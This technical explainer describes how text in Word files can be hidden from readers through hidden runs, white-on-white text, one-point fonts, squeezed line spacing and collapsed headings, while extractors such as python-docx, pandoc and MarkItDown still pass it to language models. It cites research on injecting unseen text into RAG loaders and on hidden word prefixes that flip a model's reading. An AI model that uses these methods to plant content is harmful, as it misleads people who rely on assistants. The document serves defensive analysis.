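With the rule "auto", w:line is measured in 240ths of single spacing. The standard's example in docx4java's *ST_LineSpacingRule (Line Spacing Rule)* has a value of 276, which is 1.15 times single spacing. A value of 24 is 0.1 times single spacing.

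Lines of 11-point type normally sit about 13 points apart. With line spacing set to a multiple of 0.1, they are 1.3 points apart, so ten lines take up about as much height as one normally does. The letters overlap or lose most of their height, depending on how the program draws them, so a person reading the document sees a smudge or a thin broken line instead of a paragraph.

The effect of the same w:line value depends on w:lineRule. dxpdf's *Line Spacing*, the notes for a program that converts Word files to PDF, explains that "exact" sets a fixed height and cuts off anything taller. The value is then in twentieths of a point, so 24 gives a line height of 1.2 points and the text is again unreadable. With "atLeast", 24 is only a minimum, so the line grows to fit its letters and looks normal. A checker that flagged every small w:line value without reading w:lineRule would wrongly flag these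 paragraphs.

A checker that looks only at runs would miss this method, because each run has black letters of ordinary size and the unusual value is in the paragraph properties. Zooming doesn't help the customer much, since it enlarges the letters and the line spacing equally. Selecting the paragraph and choosing single spacing makes the text readable.

### Text under a collapsed heading

Sentence E has no unusual formatting at all. Word stores the instruction to fold it away in the heading above:

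```xml
<w:p>
  <w:pPr>
    <w:pStyle w:val="Heading1"/>
    <w15:collapsed/>
  </w:pPr>
  <w:r><w:t>Contract period</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t>The contract ends in May.</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
```

The prefix is w15 instead of w because the element belongs to a set of extensions that Microsoft added after the original standard and describes in Microsoft's *[MS-DOCX]*. When a heading has this element, the paragraphs right after it with a higher heading level number "appear collapsed when the document is opened." The element doesn't mark those paragraphs as hidden, so a program that examined only the paragraph with sentence E would find no sign that it was collapsed.

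Outline levels determine how much text folds under a heading. The standard numbers them from 0 to 9, where 9 means that a paragraph has no level of its own, according to docx4java's *outlineLvl (Associated Outline Level)*. Heading 1 has level 0 and body text has level 9, so body text folds under any heading, and a Heading 2 folds under a Heading 1 along with its contents. The fold ends at the next heading of the same or a higher rank, or can run to the end of the document if there isn't one.

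An outline level doesn't change how a paragraph looks, so an author could give one to a plain line of text and collapse several pages beneath it without making the line look like a heading.

### When Word shows the folded text

Microsoft's *Collapse or expand parts of a document* suggests folding text in long documents, so that an author can show summaries and let readers open the details they want. Clicking a small triangle beside the heading folds or unfolds the text. The customer can do this without knowing about Word's hidden text options, but has to notice that there is something to unfold.

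According to Microsoft, a heading collapsed by clicking its triangle is open again when the user next opens the document, unless the author has ticked "Collapsed by default" in the Paragraph dialog. If the heading above sentence E is collapsed when the customer first opens the contract, someone has probably chosen that setting, though it may not have been the supplier. The setting is part of the paragraph's format, so a template can include it in a heading style, and every heading in that style then starts out collapsed.

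What the customer sees also depends on the settings in their copy of Word. Microsoft's *Options.ExpandHeadingsOnOpen property (Word)* describes a user option that expands every heading when a document opens. With that option on, the customer would see sentence E straight away, while a colleague with the usual settings would see only "Contract period".

Like w:vanish, the w15:collapsed element can have the value "false", and a heading with that value is not collapsed when the document opens. In the docx4java forum thread *is it possible to turn off the 2012 extensions*, a programmer wanted to get rid of a w15:collapsed element with this value that kept appearing in generated documents.

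Word 2010 and earlier show sentence E as ordinary text because they don't support the element. Other programs may do the same. Microsoft's *2.2.9 pPr Extensions* requires files that use the element to list its prefix as ignorable, so software that doesn't recognise the element can skip it and show the paragraphs below the heading like any others.

LibreOffice has its own folding feature, but users have to turn it on, and it may not fold the same text as Word. A bug report about an early version of LibreOffice 7.1 describes a Word file with several heading paragraphs in a row. In Word, collapsing the first heading hid the second and the body text after it. In LibreOffice, collapsing the first heading did nothing, and only collapsing the second hid the body text. Collabora's *Outline Folding* labels the feature experimental in Collabora Office, a related suite, where users must enable it in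 the advanced settings. With folding off, a customer who opens the contract in either program should see the end date without clicking anything.

Microsoft's help page and specification describe folding only on the screen, but Word also leaves folded text out of printouts and the PDFs it creates. It doesn't print the triangle either, so someone who receives the contract on paper sees a heading with nothing under it. An author who folds a long contract to tidy it before printing can leave out whole clauses by accident.

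### What reveals each sentence

No single action in Word reveals all four sentences. Selecting the whole document with Ctrl+A is the quickest test for sentence C, because shading then appears where the page looks blank. If the customer then sets the selected text to automatic colour and a normal size, C and D become readable. B and E remain invisible until the customer displays hidden text and unfolds the heading.

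| | In the file | In the default view | Select all | Zoom in | Unfold | Show hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | w:vanish on the run | nothing | no | no | no | **yes** |
| C | white text, white background | blank paper | **shows where it is** | no | no | no |
| D | w:sz of 2 on the run | at most a faint line | **shows where it is** | **yes** | no | no |
| E | plain text; w15:collapsed on the heading | the heading only | no | no | **yes** | no |

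## Why do text extractors return text that the page does not show?

An extractor collects characters, and the characters of the four sentences the customer misses are as ordinary as those of sentence A. Following the supplier's contract through python-docx shows where the formatting drops out. This script prints every paragraph in the body of the file:

```python
from docx import Document

for paragraph in Document("contract.docx").paragraphs:
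    print(paragraph.text)
```

For the sample file, the output is:

```
Delivery takes 30 days.
Delivery takes 60 days.
The supplier is certified.
The price excludes tax.
Contract period
The contract ends in May.
```

In Word, the customer can read only the first and fifth of these lines.

### The contract in python-docx

`Document("contract.docx")` opens the ZIP archive, uses the relationships file to find the main part, and parses its XML into a tree. `paragraphs` lists the `w:p` elements directly inside the body, in the order they appear in the file.

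The property that matters is `paragraph.text`. In python-docx's *Source code for docx.text.paragraph*, it is a single line that returns the text of the underlying `w:p` element. That element joins the text of its runs and hyperlinks, and each run joins the text of its own child elements. At the level of the run, python-docx converts elements to characters like this:

| Element inside the run | What python-docx adds to the text |
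|---|---|
| `w:t` | its characters |
| `w:tab` | a tab |
| `w:br` (line break), `w:cr` | a new line |
| `w:noBreakHyphen` | a hyphen |
| `w:drawing` | nothing |
| `w:rPr` | nothing |

The older version 0.8.11 did this with an explicit loop. The loop, in the Debian Linux archive's copy of *run.py*, goes through the run's children, checks each tag, and adds the characters when the tag is `w:t`. The project's own test for version 1.2.0, in Debian's *test_run.py*, builds a run from two line breaks, a hyphen, the word "foobar" and some tabs, then checks that the text has all of them in order. The test run has no `w:rPr`, presumably because run properties don't affect the extracted text.

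Sentence B's run has two children, a `w:rPr` that contains `w:vanish` and a `w:t` that contains the words. python-docx ignores the `w:rPr` and returns the text in the `w:t`. It returns C and D for the same reason, since their colour and size are also set in `w:rPr`. It would return E even if it did read run properties, because the instruction to fold E is in a different paragraph.

The formatting stays available through the separate `font` property, but in the source code of python-docx, `text` never calls it.

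The python-docx reference page *Text-related objects* describes `paragraph.text` as including the "visible" text of any hyperlinks. Here "visible" means the words of the link as opposed to its web address. If the supplier formatted those words as hidden, python-docx would still return them.

The same simple method also loses text that the customer can see. `paragraph.text` includes only the runs and hyperlinks directly inside the paragraph, so it misses any run that Word has wrapped in another element. Word does this when someone adds words with change tracking on, so a tracked insertion can appear on the page but be missing from the extracted text. The short script above also misses tables, because python-docx lists them separately from the body's paragraphs. Before version 1.0, `paragraph.text` left out the words of hyperlinks, which the developers treated as a fault and fixed.

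A script that edits a document can make hidden text visible. Assigning new text to `paragraph.text` replaces the paragraph's contents with a single run and removes all run-level formatting, according to the python-docx documentation. Suppose the customer runs a script to replace "days" with "working days". It reads each paragraph's text, changes it and assigns the result to `paragraph.text`. Sentence B would lose its w:vanish and appear on the page as "Delivery takes 60 working days." If a paragraph style had hidden the sentence, it would stay hidden, because the assignment keeps the paragraph's style.

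### docx2txt, docx2python and unstructured

docx2txt, a small Python library by Ankush Shah, does even less than python-docx. It has no objects for paragraphs, runs or fonts. It reads the headers, the main part and the footers as XML, goes through every element at every depth, and applies a few rules:

```
w:t           add its characters
w:tab         add a tab
w:br, w:cr    add a new line
w:p           add a blank line
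anything else add nothing
```

For sentence B, docx2txt adds a blank line when it reaches `w:p`, nothing for `w:r`, `w:rPr` and `w:vanish`, and then "Delivery takes 60 days." when it reaches `w:t`. It visits `w:vanish`, the element that hides the sentence, but has no rule for it. It also has no rule for `w:color` in C, `w:sz` in D or `w15:collapsed` in the heading above E.

Because docx2txt looks at every depth, it finds text in tables, text boxes and tracked insertions without any special code. But it can also pick up tab stop definitions, which have the same element name as tab characters, `w:tab`, so a paragraph with custom tab stops can come out with extra tabs in front of it. Word also often stores the contents of a text box twice, once for current programs and once for older ones, and docx2txt can return both copies.

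docx2python began as a reworking of docx2txt, though little of the original code is left. It extracts headers, footers, footnotes, endnotes, comments, document properties and images as well as the body, and keeps track of each paragraph's position in a numbered list. By default it returns the words without their appearance. An optional HTML mode keeps some run formatting as tags around the text, including colour and size, so a developer who turned it on could see that C is white and D is tiny. Hidden text isn't among the kinds of formatting it marks.

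unstructured, which prepares many file types for language models, uses python-docx to read Word files. It sorts paragraphs into categories such as titles, list items and ordinary prose. It also records which words are bold or italic, since emphasis can help an application decide what is important. To do that it has to look at the formatting of each run, but it doesn't check whether the run is hidden.

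### Which library a framework uses

Many developers never choose these libraries directly. They use a framework such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, which supplies ready-made parts for building applications on language models. One part, the document loader, is a short piece of code that passes a file to an extractor and wraps the result in the framework's format.

In their 2025 releases, the two frameworks connected Word files to extractors as follows:

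| Framework | Loader | Extractor |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Docx2txtLoader | docx2txt |
| LangChain | UnstructuredWordDocumentLoader | unstructured, and through it python-docx |
| LlamaIndex | DocxReader | docx2txt |

Frameworks change such connections often, so a developer should check the import lines of the installed version. The defaults matter most, because a developer who points a framework at a folder of mixed files may not know which loader handles the contract. In those releases, LangChain's folder loader used unstructured by default, and LlamaIndex's used DocxReader. With either default, the model would receive sentences B to E, but a clause in a text box would probably reach it only through LlamaIndex.

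*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) shows the same dependence for PDFs. It tested seven LangChain PDF loaders on files that exploit differences in how software reads a PDF, and found that the outcome depended on the loader, not on LangChain itself. The loaders behaved so differently that two test files were enough to distinguish the software behind them. Knowing that an application uses LangChain is therefore little help in predicting what the model receives, for Word files as much as for PDFs.

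### Why nobody treats this as a bug

python-docx is a library for creating, reading and changing Word files, and it has never tried to reproduce a page. When Word saves a document, it can leave markers in the text showing where its pages last ended. python-docx can read those markers but never writes them, because "it has no rendering function", as its documentation puts it.

An editing library that left out hidden text would be faulty. If the supplier changed its company name and used a script to update its contracts, the script would have to change the hidden passages too, or the old name would reappear when someone displayed hidden text. A lawyer searching thousands of files for evidence would also want matches in hidden text, perhaps more than anywhere else. Li similarly attributes the difference between extracted and displayed text to reading content that Office applications hide, not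 to a parsing bug.

Problems arise when a developer uses the same output for a different purpose. An assistant that answers questions about a contract stands in for someone reading it, so the text it receives should match the page. The people who wrote the extractor never promised this. The framework passes on whatever the extractor returns, and the application's developer may assume that a "document loader" loads the document as people see it. The customer can therefore get an answer based on sentence C even when each piece of software works as designed.

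An option to leave out hidden text would take only a line or two of code where w:vanish is set directly on the run. The other cases depend on the styles and, for white text, on the colour behind each run, and a library written to avoid layout has no code to work these out.

### Why font.hidden is not enough

python-docx already has a property for hidden text, `run.font.hidden`, and a programmer who learns about sentence B will probably try it:

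```python
kept = [run.text for run in paragraph.runs if not run.font.hidden]
```

This removes the original sentence B. But `hidden` is `None` when the run leaves the matter to its styles, and Python's `not` treats `None` the same as `False`. The filter therefore keeps every run that doesn't mention w:vanish, including any that a style hides. These are the results for the four versions of sentence B described earlier:

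| Version of sentence B | In Word | `font.hidden` | The filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One style turns hiding on | hidden | `None` | keeps it (wrong) |
| 2. Two styles turn it on | visible | `None` | keeps it |
| 3. Direct formatting turns it on | hidden | `True` | removes it |
| 4. A style turns it on, direct formatting turns it off | visible | `False` | keeps it |

The property is `None` for both version 1, which Word hides, and version 2, which Word shows, so no test of this property alone can get both right. Keeping only runs with the value `False` would remove version 1, but it would also remove version 2, sentence A and almost everything else in the contract, because the property is rarely set in ordinary text.

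The filter also drops hyperlink text, because `paragraph.runs` lists only the runs directly inside the paragraph, and a hyperlink's words are in runs inside the link. If "30 days" in sentence A were a link, the filtered text would read "Delivery takes ." To keep the linked words, the programmer would have to use `iter_inner_content()`, which returns runs and hyperlinks in order, and then check the runs inside each link.

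Sentences C, D and E pass the filter because none of them has `w:vanish`. python-docx has properties for a run's colour and size, but a run that gets its size from a style again returns `None`. When the size is set on the run, as in D, the number can be confusing because python-docx measures fonts in English Metric Units, so a one-point font has a size of 12700. python-docx has no property that would identify E. The paragraph settings it documents cover alignment, indents, spacing and page breaks, but not collapsed headings, so the programmer would have to look for `w15:collapsed` in the XML.

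### What happens when researchers test extractors

Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested document loaders before Li did, in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*. They focused on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a stored collection of documents for passages related to a question and gives those passages to a model. Someone who gets a doctored file into the collection can influence answers to people who have never seen the file.

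"The Hidden Threat in Plain Text: Attacking RAG Data Loaders" tested 19 techniques against five popular loaders, using Word, HTML and PDF files, and the attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. It also reports high success rates for the techniques on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants service.

The 74.4% figure combines three formats and two kinds of attack, so it isn't a rate for unseen text in Word files alone. One kind is content injection, which adds text that people can't see, like the supplier's sentence C. The other, content obfuscation, disrupts visible text so that software misreads it, for example by replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. PhantomText, the toolkit that accompanies the study, includes injection through zero-size and nearly zero-size fonts, transparent text and a variant named "vanish". Its public version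 lists text that matches its background as still in development, so it doesn't yet provide a ready test for white-on-white text.

Li tested individual extractors and reported separate results for Word. Li put a different marker string, called a canary, in each place where an Office file can hold text, such as the body, a footer, a comment or a hidden run. Li called each kind of place a channel. Li then ran every extractor on the marked files through its default interface and searched the output for the canaries to see which channels the extractor had returned.

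A string could also be missing from the output because the test file was faulty. To rule this out, Li dumped the raw text of every XML part. If a canary appeared in the dump but not in the output, it must have been lost or altered during extraction. For extractors written in Python, Li also recorded which parts of the ZIP archive they opened.

Li also analysed the source code to find which XML elements the libraries can read. python-docx can read 122 elements and 58 attributes, far more than the few elements that contribute to `paragraph.text`, so Li needed both methods. For example, python-docx can read `w:vanish` through `font.hidden`, but only a test of the output shows whether it uses that information when it returns text.

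To decide which channels a person would see, Li used Word's default view. A canary that was invisible there but present in the output counted as an injection, and one that was visible there but absent from the output counted as an omission. The study covered ten extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, six of which can read Word files:

| Extractor | Invisible channels returned | Visible channels left out |
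|---|---|---|
| python-docx | 1 | 6 |
| unstructured | 1 | 6 |
| Docling | 1 | 4 |
| docx2python | 2 | 4 |
| markitdown | 2 | 3 |
| Tika/POI | 3 | 1 |

Python-docx and unstructured both missed more than half of the ten visible channels in the marked Word files, including headers, footers, footnotes, text boxes and content controls (the fillable fields in forms). Their counts are the same, as one would expect if unstructured gets its text from python-docx. Across the table, extractors that miss less visible text also tend to return more invisible text. An extractor that reads more of the file gets more of both kinds unless it also checks what Word would display.

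These are counts of channels, not of words or documents, and Li doesn't list which channels make up each number. So we can't tell from Docling's count of 1, for example, whether it would return sentence B. docx2txt wasn't among the ten, even though both frameworks have used it.

Li gives more direct evidence for two of the tools. When run on the test report described earlier, python-docx and markitdown both returned the hidden certification claim as ordinary text. For python-docx, this result is expected from the source code.

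Hidden text is also fairly common. Li searched a random sample of 1,000 Word documents from a collection of government files and from national open-data websites, and found hidden runs containing text in 71 of them, or about 7%. Nothing suggests that the writers meant to deceive anyone, and government documents may differ from business contracts. But an organisation that loads thousands of similar files into an assistant can expect some of them to contain hidden text.

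### How a hidden prefix changes a visible word

So far each unseen passage has been a whole sentence. An author can also hide part of a word, and the extractor will join it to the part that is visible. Li demonstrates this with a compliance finding that reads "authorized" on the page. The XML contains two runs:

```xml
<w:r>
  <w:rPr><w:vanish/></w:rPr>
  <w:t>un</w:t>
</w:r>
<w:r>
  <w:t>authorized</w:t>
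</w:r>
```

Suppose a Word file contains a hidden run, "un", followed by a visible run, "authorized". Word leaves out the hidden run and closes the gap, so the reader sees "authorized" with normal spacing. An extractor that returns hidden runs and joins runs without a separator produces "unauthorized".

Li tested the joining separately by splitting "unauthorized" into two runs and passing it to the six Word extractors. All six joined the runs with no boundary between them. An extractor will therefore attach a hidden prefix to the visible word if it also returns hidden runs, as python-docx and markitdown do.

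Joining runs is correct for ordinary text. Word often splits words into several runs as people edit, so almost every document contains split words in its XML. If the supplier had corrected a typing error in sentence C, "certified" might be stored as "certi" and "fied". An extractor that put a space between runs would return "certi fied" and damage text throughout the file. Li left split words out of the survey of real documents because their presence doesn't indicate whether anyone has tampered with the file.

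Other prefixes work too, including "non", "dis", "in" and "im". The method also works on numbers. If the supplier put a hidden "1" in front of the "30" in sentence A, the customer would read that delivery takes 30 days, but python-docx would return "Delivery takes 130 days."

This is harder to notice in the extracted text than sentence B, which conflicts with sentence A. With the hidden "1", the extracted text has only one delivery time, so nothing contradicts it. A filter that looks for suspicious wording won't help either, because "unauthorized" is an ordinary word and 130 is an ordinary number. The evidence is in the run properties, which the extractor has discarded.

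PDF extractors join text less predictably than Word extractors. One of the test files in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* had a hidden suffix, flattened to zero height, after some visible text. Depending on the LangChain loader, the suffix came out joined to the visible text, somewhere else, only in part, or not at all. Someone tampering with a PDF would therefore need to know which loader the victim uses. All six Word extractors that Li tested join runs in the same way, so someone tampering with a Word file would only have to guess whether the victim's extractor returns hidden text.

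## Do any converters respect hidden, white or tiny formatting?

Some converters respect hidden formatting, but not white or tiny formatting. Word's programming interface can leave out sentence B, and a program that lays out pages normally drops it because there is nothing to draw. Pandoc and MarkItDown, which developers often use to prepare Word files for language models, keep sentence B. Apache Tika and Docling, also often used for this, probably keep it too. None of these four converters is known to leave out text because it is white or tiny.

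### Saving from Word as PDF, HTML or plain text

Printing the contract to PDF follows Word's print settings, so the PDF should contain sentence A without B unless the customer has ticked "Print hidden text". If they have, the PDF will contain both sentences, and the hidden one can't be distinguished from the other in any later step.

Word's "Save as PDF" command probably works the same way, but the evidence is thin. According to a feature request on the feedback site of Telerik, which sells document-processing libraries, hidden text "is not exported to PDF." The sentence seems to describe Word, but the request includes no test and doesn't mention the printing option.

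The request also lists how other formats mark hidden text. RTF, an older Microsoft format, uses the code `\v`. In HTML the counterpart is the style `display: none`, which becomes hidden text when a program converts the page to .docx. If Word uses the same mapping in the other direction, sentence B would look roughly like this in a saved web page:

```html
<p><span style="display: none">Delivery takes 60 days.</span></p>
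```

A browser would not show the hidden sentence, but a program that strips the tags to extract the text would return it. Saving as HTML would therefore leave the words in the file but mark them as hidden in a way that more software understands.

Plain text can't store formatting, so Word's export has to either drop sentence B or turn it into an ordinary line. It's worth testing the export on a document with a known hidden sentence before using it to clean a file.

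### IncludeHiddenText

A macro gives more control, through the IncludeHiddenText switch described earlier. Microsoft describes the switch as applying when hidden text isn't displayed, so a careful macro turns the display off first:

```vba
With ActiveDocument.ActiveWindow.View
    .ShowAll = False           ' the Show/Hide ¶ button
    .ShowHiddenText = False    ' the "Hidden text" checkbox
End With

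Dim body As Range
Set body = ActiveDocument.Content
body.TextRetrievalMode.IncludeHiddenText = False
Debug.Print body.Text
```

For the supplier's contract, this should print everything except sentence B. It should handle all four versions of B, including the two where styles alone determine whether the text is hidden, because Word works out the effective formatting itself. The switch covers only hidden text, so C and D stay in the output. Microsoft's description doesn't mention collapsed headings, so it's unclear whether E would be printed.

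However, the macro needs a running copy of Word. That is fine on the customer's own computer but awkward for a service that processes thousands of uploads on Linux servers.

### LibreOffice and antiword

Services that can't run Word often use LibreOffice, which can convert files without opening a window:

```
soffice --headless --convert-to pdf contract.docx
soffice --headless --convert-to txt:Text contract.docx
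```

The first command lays out pages, so it should leave out sentence B for the same reason Word's printing does. It may well include sentence E, because LibreOffice's folding feature is off unless the user turns it on. A customer who makes the PDF in Word and a colleague who makes it in LibreOffice could therefore get different contracts, one with an end date and one without.

The second command writes plain text, which doesn't need a page layout, so the result for PDF doesn't carry over to it.

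Antiword is an older free program that reads .doc, the binary format Word used before .docx. Its `-s` option includes hidden text, which implies that it leaves such text out by default. If so, it is a useful precedent, because its developer made hidden text opt-in even in a small text extractor that doesn't try to reproduce the page on screen. However, antiword can't open the supplier's .docx file.

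### Pandoc

Pandoc is a free command-line program that converts between dozens of document formats, including from Word to Markdown and HTML. Its source code is public, and the part that reads Word files shows how Pandoc handles each of the four sentences.

For each ordinary run, Pandoc 3.8 collects the contents (characters, tabs, line breaks, special hyphens and symbols) and a record of the formatting, without checking whether Word would display the run. *Text.Pandoc.Readers.Docx.Parse.Styles* (Rosenthal and Yakimov, version 3.0) defines this record with fields for bold, italics, small capitals, strikethrough, text direction, highlighting, superscripts and subscripts, underlining and the character style. It has no fields for hidden text, colour or size, so no later step in pandoc can detect that B was hidden, C white or D tiny.

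Sentence E appears in pandoc's output because pandoc doesn't read `w15:collapsed`, the instruction that folds it. Pandoc records paragraph properties such as style, numbering, alignment and indentation, but not line spacing, so squeezed lines also come out as normal text.

A test with a coding agent supports this reading of the code. Li found that GitHub's Copilot CLI converted Word documents with pandoc. When given the file with the hidden prefix "un", Copilot reported the finding as unauthorized in all ten trials, as expected if pandoc returned the prefix. This evidence is indirect because the agent chooses its tools afresh in each run.

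Pandoc does handle tracked changes. In *Text.Pandoc.Readers.Docx*, Rosenthal lets users accept the changes, reject them or keep everything with labels. By default, pandoc accepts them, dropping deleted text and keeping inserted text. It also leaves out comments unless the user chooses to keep everything. The reader has no similar option for hidden text, although it could have one.

Other parts of the file that Word hides get different treatment:

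- Pandoc recognises the hidden codes that mark index terms and stores each entry as an attribute, so the term doesn't appear a second time in the sentence.
- Pandoc checks a paragraph mark for tracked changes but not for `w:vanish` or `w:specVanish`. The run-in heading "Terms." would therefore come out as a separate heading above the sentence that Word shows beside it.
- Pandoc labels highlighted text as "mark" whatever the highlight's colour. A name that someone has blacked out with a black highlight would appear in the output as readable, emphasised text.

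### How much work a hidden-text option would take in pandoc

The direct case would be easy to support. Pandoc 2.10, an older version, already has a function that reads on/off properties and handles every value that `w:vanish` can take, so it could read that element too. Between versions 2.10 and 3.0, the developers added highlighting and separate settings for scripts such as Arabic to the formatting record, so extending it is routine.

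Styles would be harder. Pandoc takes a run's own setting if there is one and otherwise looks in its character style. It doesn't collect character formatting from paragraph styles, and it doesn't reverse a property when a second style turns it on. If a developer added `w:vanish` and changed nothing else, the four versions of sentence B would come out like this:

| Version of sentence B | In Word | In the modified pandoc |
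|---|---|---|
| 1. The paragraph style turns hiding on | hidden | visible (wrong) |
| 2. The paragraph and character styles both turn it on | visible | hidden (wrong) |
| 3. Direct formatting turns it on | hidden | hidden |
| 4. The paragraph style turns it on, direct formatting turns it off | visible | visible |

The error in version 2 is more worrying because the converter would delete a sentence that the customer can read. A developer could avoid this by making the converter act only on direct formatting, but it would then miss text that a character style hides.

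Users do have a partial workaround. With the setting described in Pandoc's *15.2 Input*, the reader keeps the names of styles in its output. Version 2 would then look something like this in Markdown:

```
::: {custom-style="Internal"}
[Delivery takes 60 days.]{custom-style="Draft"}
:::
```

A company that knows its templates use the Internal style for hidden notes could remove every passage with that style name. This would correctly remove version 1, but it would also remove versions 2 and 4, which are visible, and keep version 3, which has no style to match. A more careful script could get version 2 right by treating passages with both names as visible, but it would still miss direct settings because pandoc has already dropped them.

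MacFarlane (2026), in *ANN*, announced pandoc 3.10 in June 2026, so the newest release may differ in detail from the versions described here.

### Mammoth and MarkItDown

Mammoth converts Word files to HTML on the assumption that a document's styles carry its meaning and its appearance matters little. A paragraph in the style Heading 1 becomes a top-level heading, whatever its font, size or colour. Mammoth's documentation for version 1.9.0 describes this as a way to get simple, clean HTML, and it is a sensible choice for most web publishing. This approach also means that C and D reach the output as ordinary text. A second function, `extractRawText`, ignores all formatting.

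Mammoth's documentation doesn't mention hidden text. Users can write rules for bold, italic, underlined, struck-through, capitalised and highlighted text, but not for `w:vanish`. The rules for bold and similar properties match only formatting set directly on the text, not formatting inherited from styles.

Rules can match colour only in highlights. A rule can pick out text with a black or white highlight, for example, but a match alone doesn't mean the text is unreadable, since white letters on a black highlight are easy to read.

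Mammoth can drop text by the name of its style. This rule removes every paragraph in the style Internal:

```
p[style-name='Internal'] => !
```

It has the same weakness as filtering pandoc's output by style name, and gets only version 1 of sentence B right.

A Word file can also contain its own set of these rules, which Mammoth applies by default. Suppose the supplier puts sentence A in a style called Delivery and embeds a rule that drops that style. Word would still show the customer "Delivery takes 30 days." Mammoth should omit that sentence and return "Delivery takes 60 days." The model would then lack the contradiction that might have exposed B. A developer can prevent this by setting `includeEmbeddedStyleMap` to false, and probably should for any file from outside the organisation.

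MarkItDown uses the Python version of Mammoth to extract text from Word files, so Li's tests of MarkItDown are also evidence about Mammoth. As described earlier, the hidden certification claim appeared in MarkItDown's output. Li later made 28 more test files, seven for each of four kinds of attack, including hidden runs and white text on a white page. In all 28 files, MarkItDown's output differed from what a person would see. This is the most direct measurement of white text in a Word converter, and it agrees with Mammoth's stated policy of ignoring colour.

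Li didn't report a test of one-point text or collapsed headings in MarkItDown. According to its documentation, Mammoth ignores font size, so it converts one-point text like any other text. Nothing in its list of supported features suggests that it treats collapsed headings differently, but the list doesn't rule that out.

### Apache Tika and Docling

Apache Tika extracts text from many kinds of files and is common in search systems. It handles Word files using Apache POI, a Java library. For version 2.9.0, Apache Tika's *Class RunProperties* lists settings for bold, italics, strikethrough and underlining, but none for hidden text, colour or size. Code that relied on these settings alone couldn't leave out B, C or D, though another part of Tika could still remove hidden runs before it records the settings.

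Li found that four kinds of invisible text in Word files reached the output of at least one extractor. Hidden text must be one of them, because python-docx returned the hidden certification claim. Tika returned three of the four. The one it missed could be hidden text, but that looks unlikely given the class above.

Docling, a converter that began at IBM, returned just one of the four, and it was probably hidden text. The count alone would make this unlikely, but Docling opens Word files with python-docx, which also returned exactly one, and python-docx's one has to be hidden text. Docling's developers could still have added a check of their own.

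Some libraries keep the formatting information. For the Rust library docx-rs, Docs.rs' *Struct RunProperty* lists fields for `vanish` and `specVanish` alongside colour and both font sizes. A developer who builds a converter on docx-rs could test for hidden text without working with the XML directly but, as with `font.hidden` in python-docx, would have to add that check themselves.

### What survives a detour through PDF

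Some developers convert Word files to PDF and then extract the text from the PDF. Because a PDF describes finished pages, this solves the problem for sentence B, but usually not for C or D.

To see why, consider what the converter has to write. A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions that choose a colour and a font, move to a position and draw some characters. Here is the contract's page, much simplified:

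```
BT
0 0 0 rg   /F1 11 Tf   1 0 0 1 72 700 Tm   (Delivery takes 30 days.) Tj
1 1 1 rg   /F1 11 Tf   1 0 0 1 72 680 Tm   (The supplier is certified.) Tj
0 0 0 rg   /F1  1 Tf   1 0 0 1 72 660 Tm   (The price excludes tax.) Tj
ET
```

In each line, `rg` sets the colour (three zeros for black, three ones for white), `Tf` sets the font and its size, `Tm` sets the position, and `Tj` draws the text. Sentence B has no line because the program that laid out the page had nothing to draw for it. Sentence C has a line because white text still has to be drawn. Sentence D has a line with a font size of 1. Sentence E has no line if Word made the PDF with the heading collapsed.

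An extractor that then reads the characters from this list runs into the original problem again. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* explains that drawing a PDF page and extracting its text are separate processes, and that the PDF standard doesn't require their results to agree. The extractor mainly has to work out which characters the codes stand for, which it can do without considering their colour. In that study, the techniques that put unseen text into extractors' output included colour, transparency and scaling text down to nothing.

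The run of half-point text that got past Li's text-layer check is a more direct test of sentence D. One-point text is twice as large, so it should survive too.

A few PDF tools try to compare the extracted text with the visible page. OpenDataLoader, an extractor for AI applications, advertises built-in filters for text that doesn't match what a PDF viewer displays. The PDF study tested OpenDataLoader's default configuration and found that the filters it examined catch only some ways of hiding text. For Word files, the nearest equivalent is Li's experimental converter, Prism, which drops hidden text and white text on a white page but misses half-point text.

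The result of going through PDF also depends on who makes the PDF. If the customer converts the Word file with the usual settings, the PDF omits sentence B. If the supplier sends a finished PDF, it can contain text hidden by methods that Word files don't have. For instance, PDF has a drawing mode that places characters on the page without painting them. An extractor may return these characters even though no person can see them at any zoom.

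### Reading the page image

The remaining option is to discard the text layer and run character-recognition software on an image of the page. White text on a white page doesn't show in the image, so C disappears along with B. The software may still pick up near-white text, because it can read some shades that people can't.

For D, the result depends on the resolution of the picture. At 200 dots per inch, a one-point letter is less than three pixels high, too small to form a recognisable shape. At 1,200 dots per inch it is almost 17 pixels high, about the same as ordinary 11-point type at 110 dots per inch, so a very detailed scan could make the sentence readable again. Li's rendering tool reads images in this way, but Li left testing it on tiny text for later work.

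A service that reads images may not do so every time. One commercial web chat in the PDF study showed no sign of reading unseen text in short PDFs but did in longer ones, apparently because it switched to text extraction. A customer who tested the service with a one-page sample could wrongly conclude that a 60-page contract was safe.

### Results by converter

In the table, "unknown" means the evidence does not settle the case. "Not checked" means the program's documentation or code may well contain the answer, and any entry given is only an expectation.

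| Converter or route | B (hidden) | C (white) | D (one point) | E (collapsed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word to PDF, text layer | left out by default, documented | returned, measured on other PDFs | returned, measured at half a point | left out, not checked |
| Word to PDF, page image | left out by default, documented | left out, documented | unknown, probably left out | left out, not checked |
| Word to HTML or plain text | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |
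| Word macro with IncludeHiddenText off | left out, documented | returned, documented | returned, documented | unknown |
| LibreOffice to PDF, text layer | left out, not checked | returned, not checked | returned, not checked | returned, not checked |
| LibreOffice to plain text | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| antiword (.doc only) | left out without `-s`, not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |
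| pandoc | returned, read from code | returned, read from code | returned, read from code | returned, read from code |
| Mammoth and MarkItDown | returned, measured | returned, measured | returned, documented | unknown |
| Apache Tika/POI | unknown, probably returned | unknown, probably returned | unknown, probably returned | unknown |
| Docling | unknown, probably returned | unknown | unknown | unknown |
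| python-docx, for comparison | returned, measured | returned, read from code | returned, read from code | returned, read from code |

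## What do AI assistants do with text the reader cannot see?

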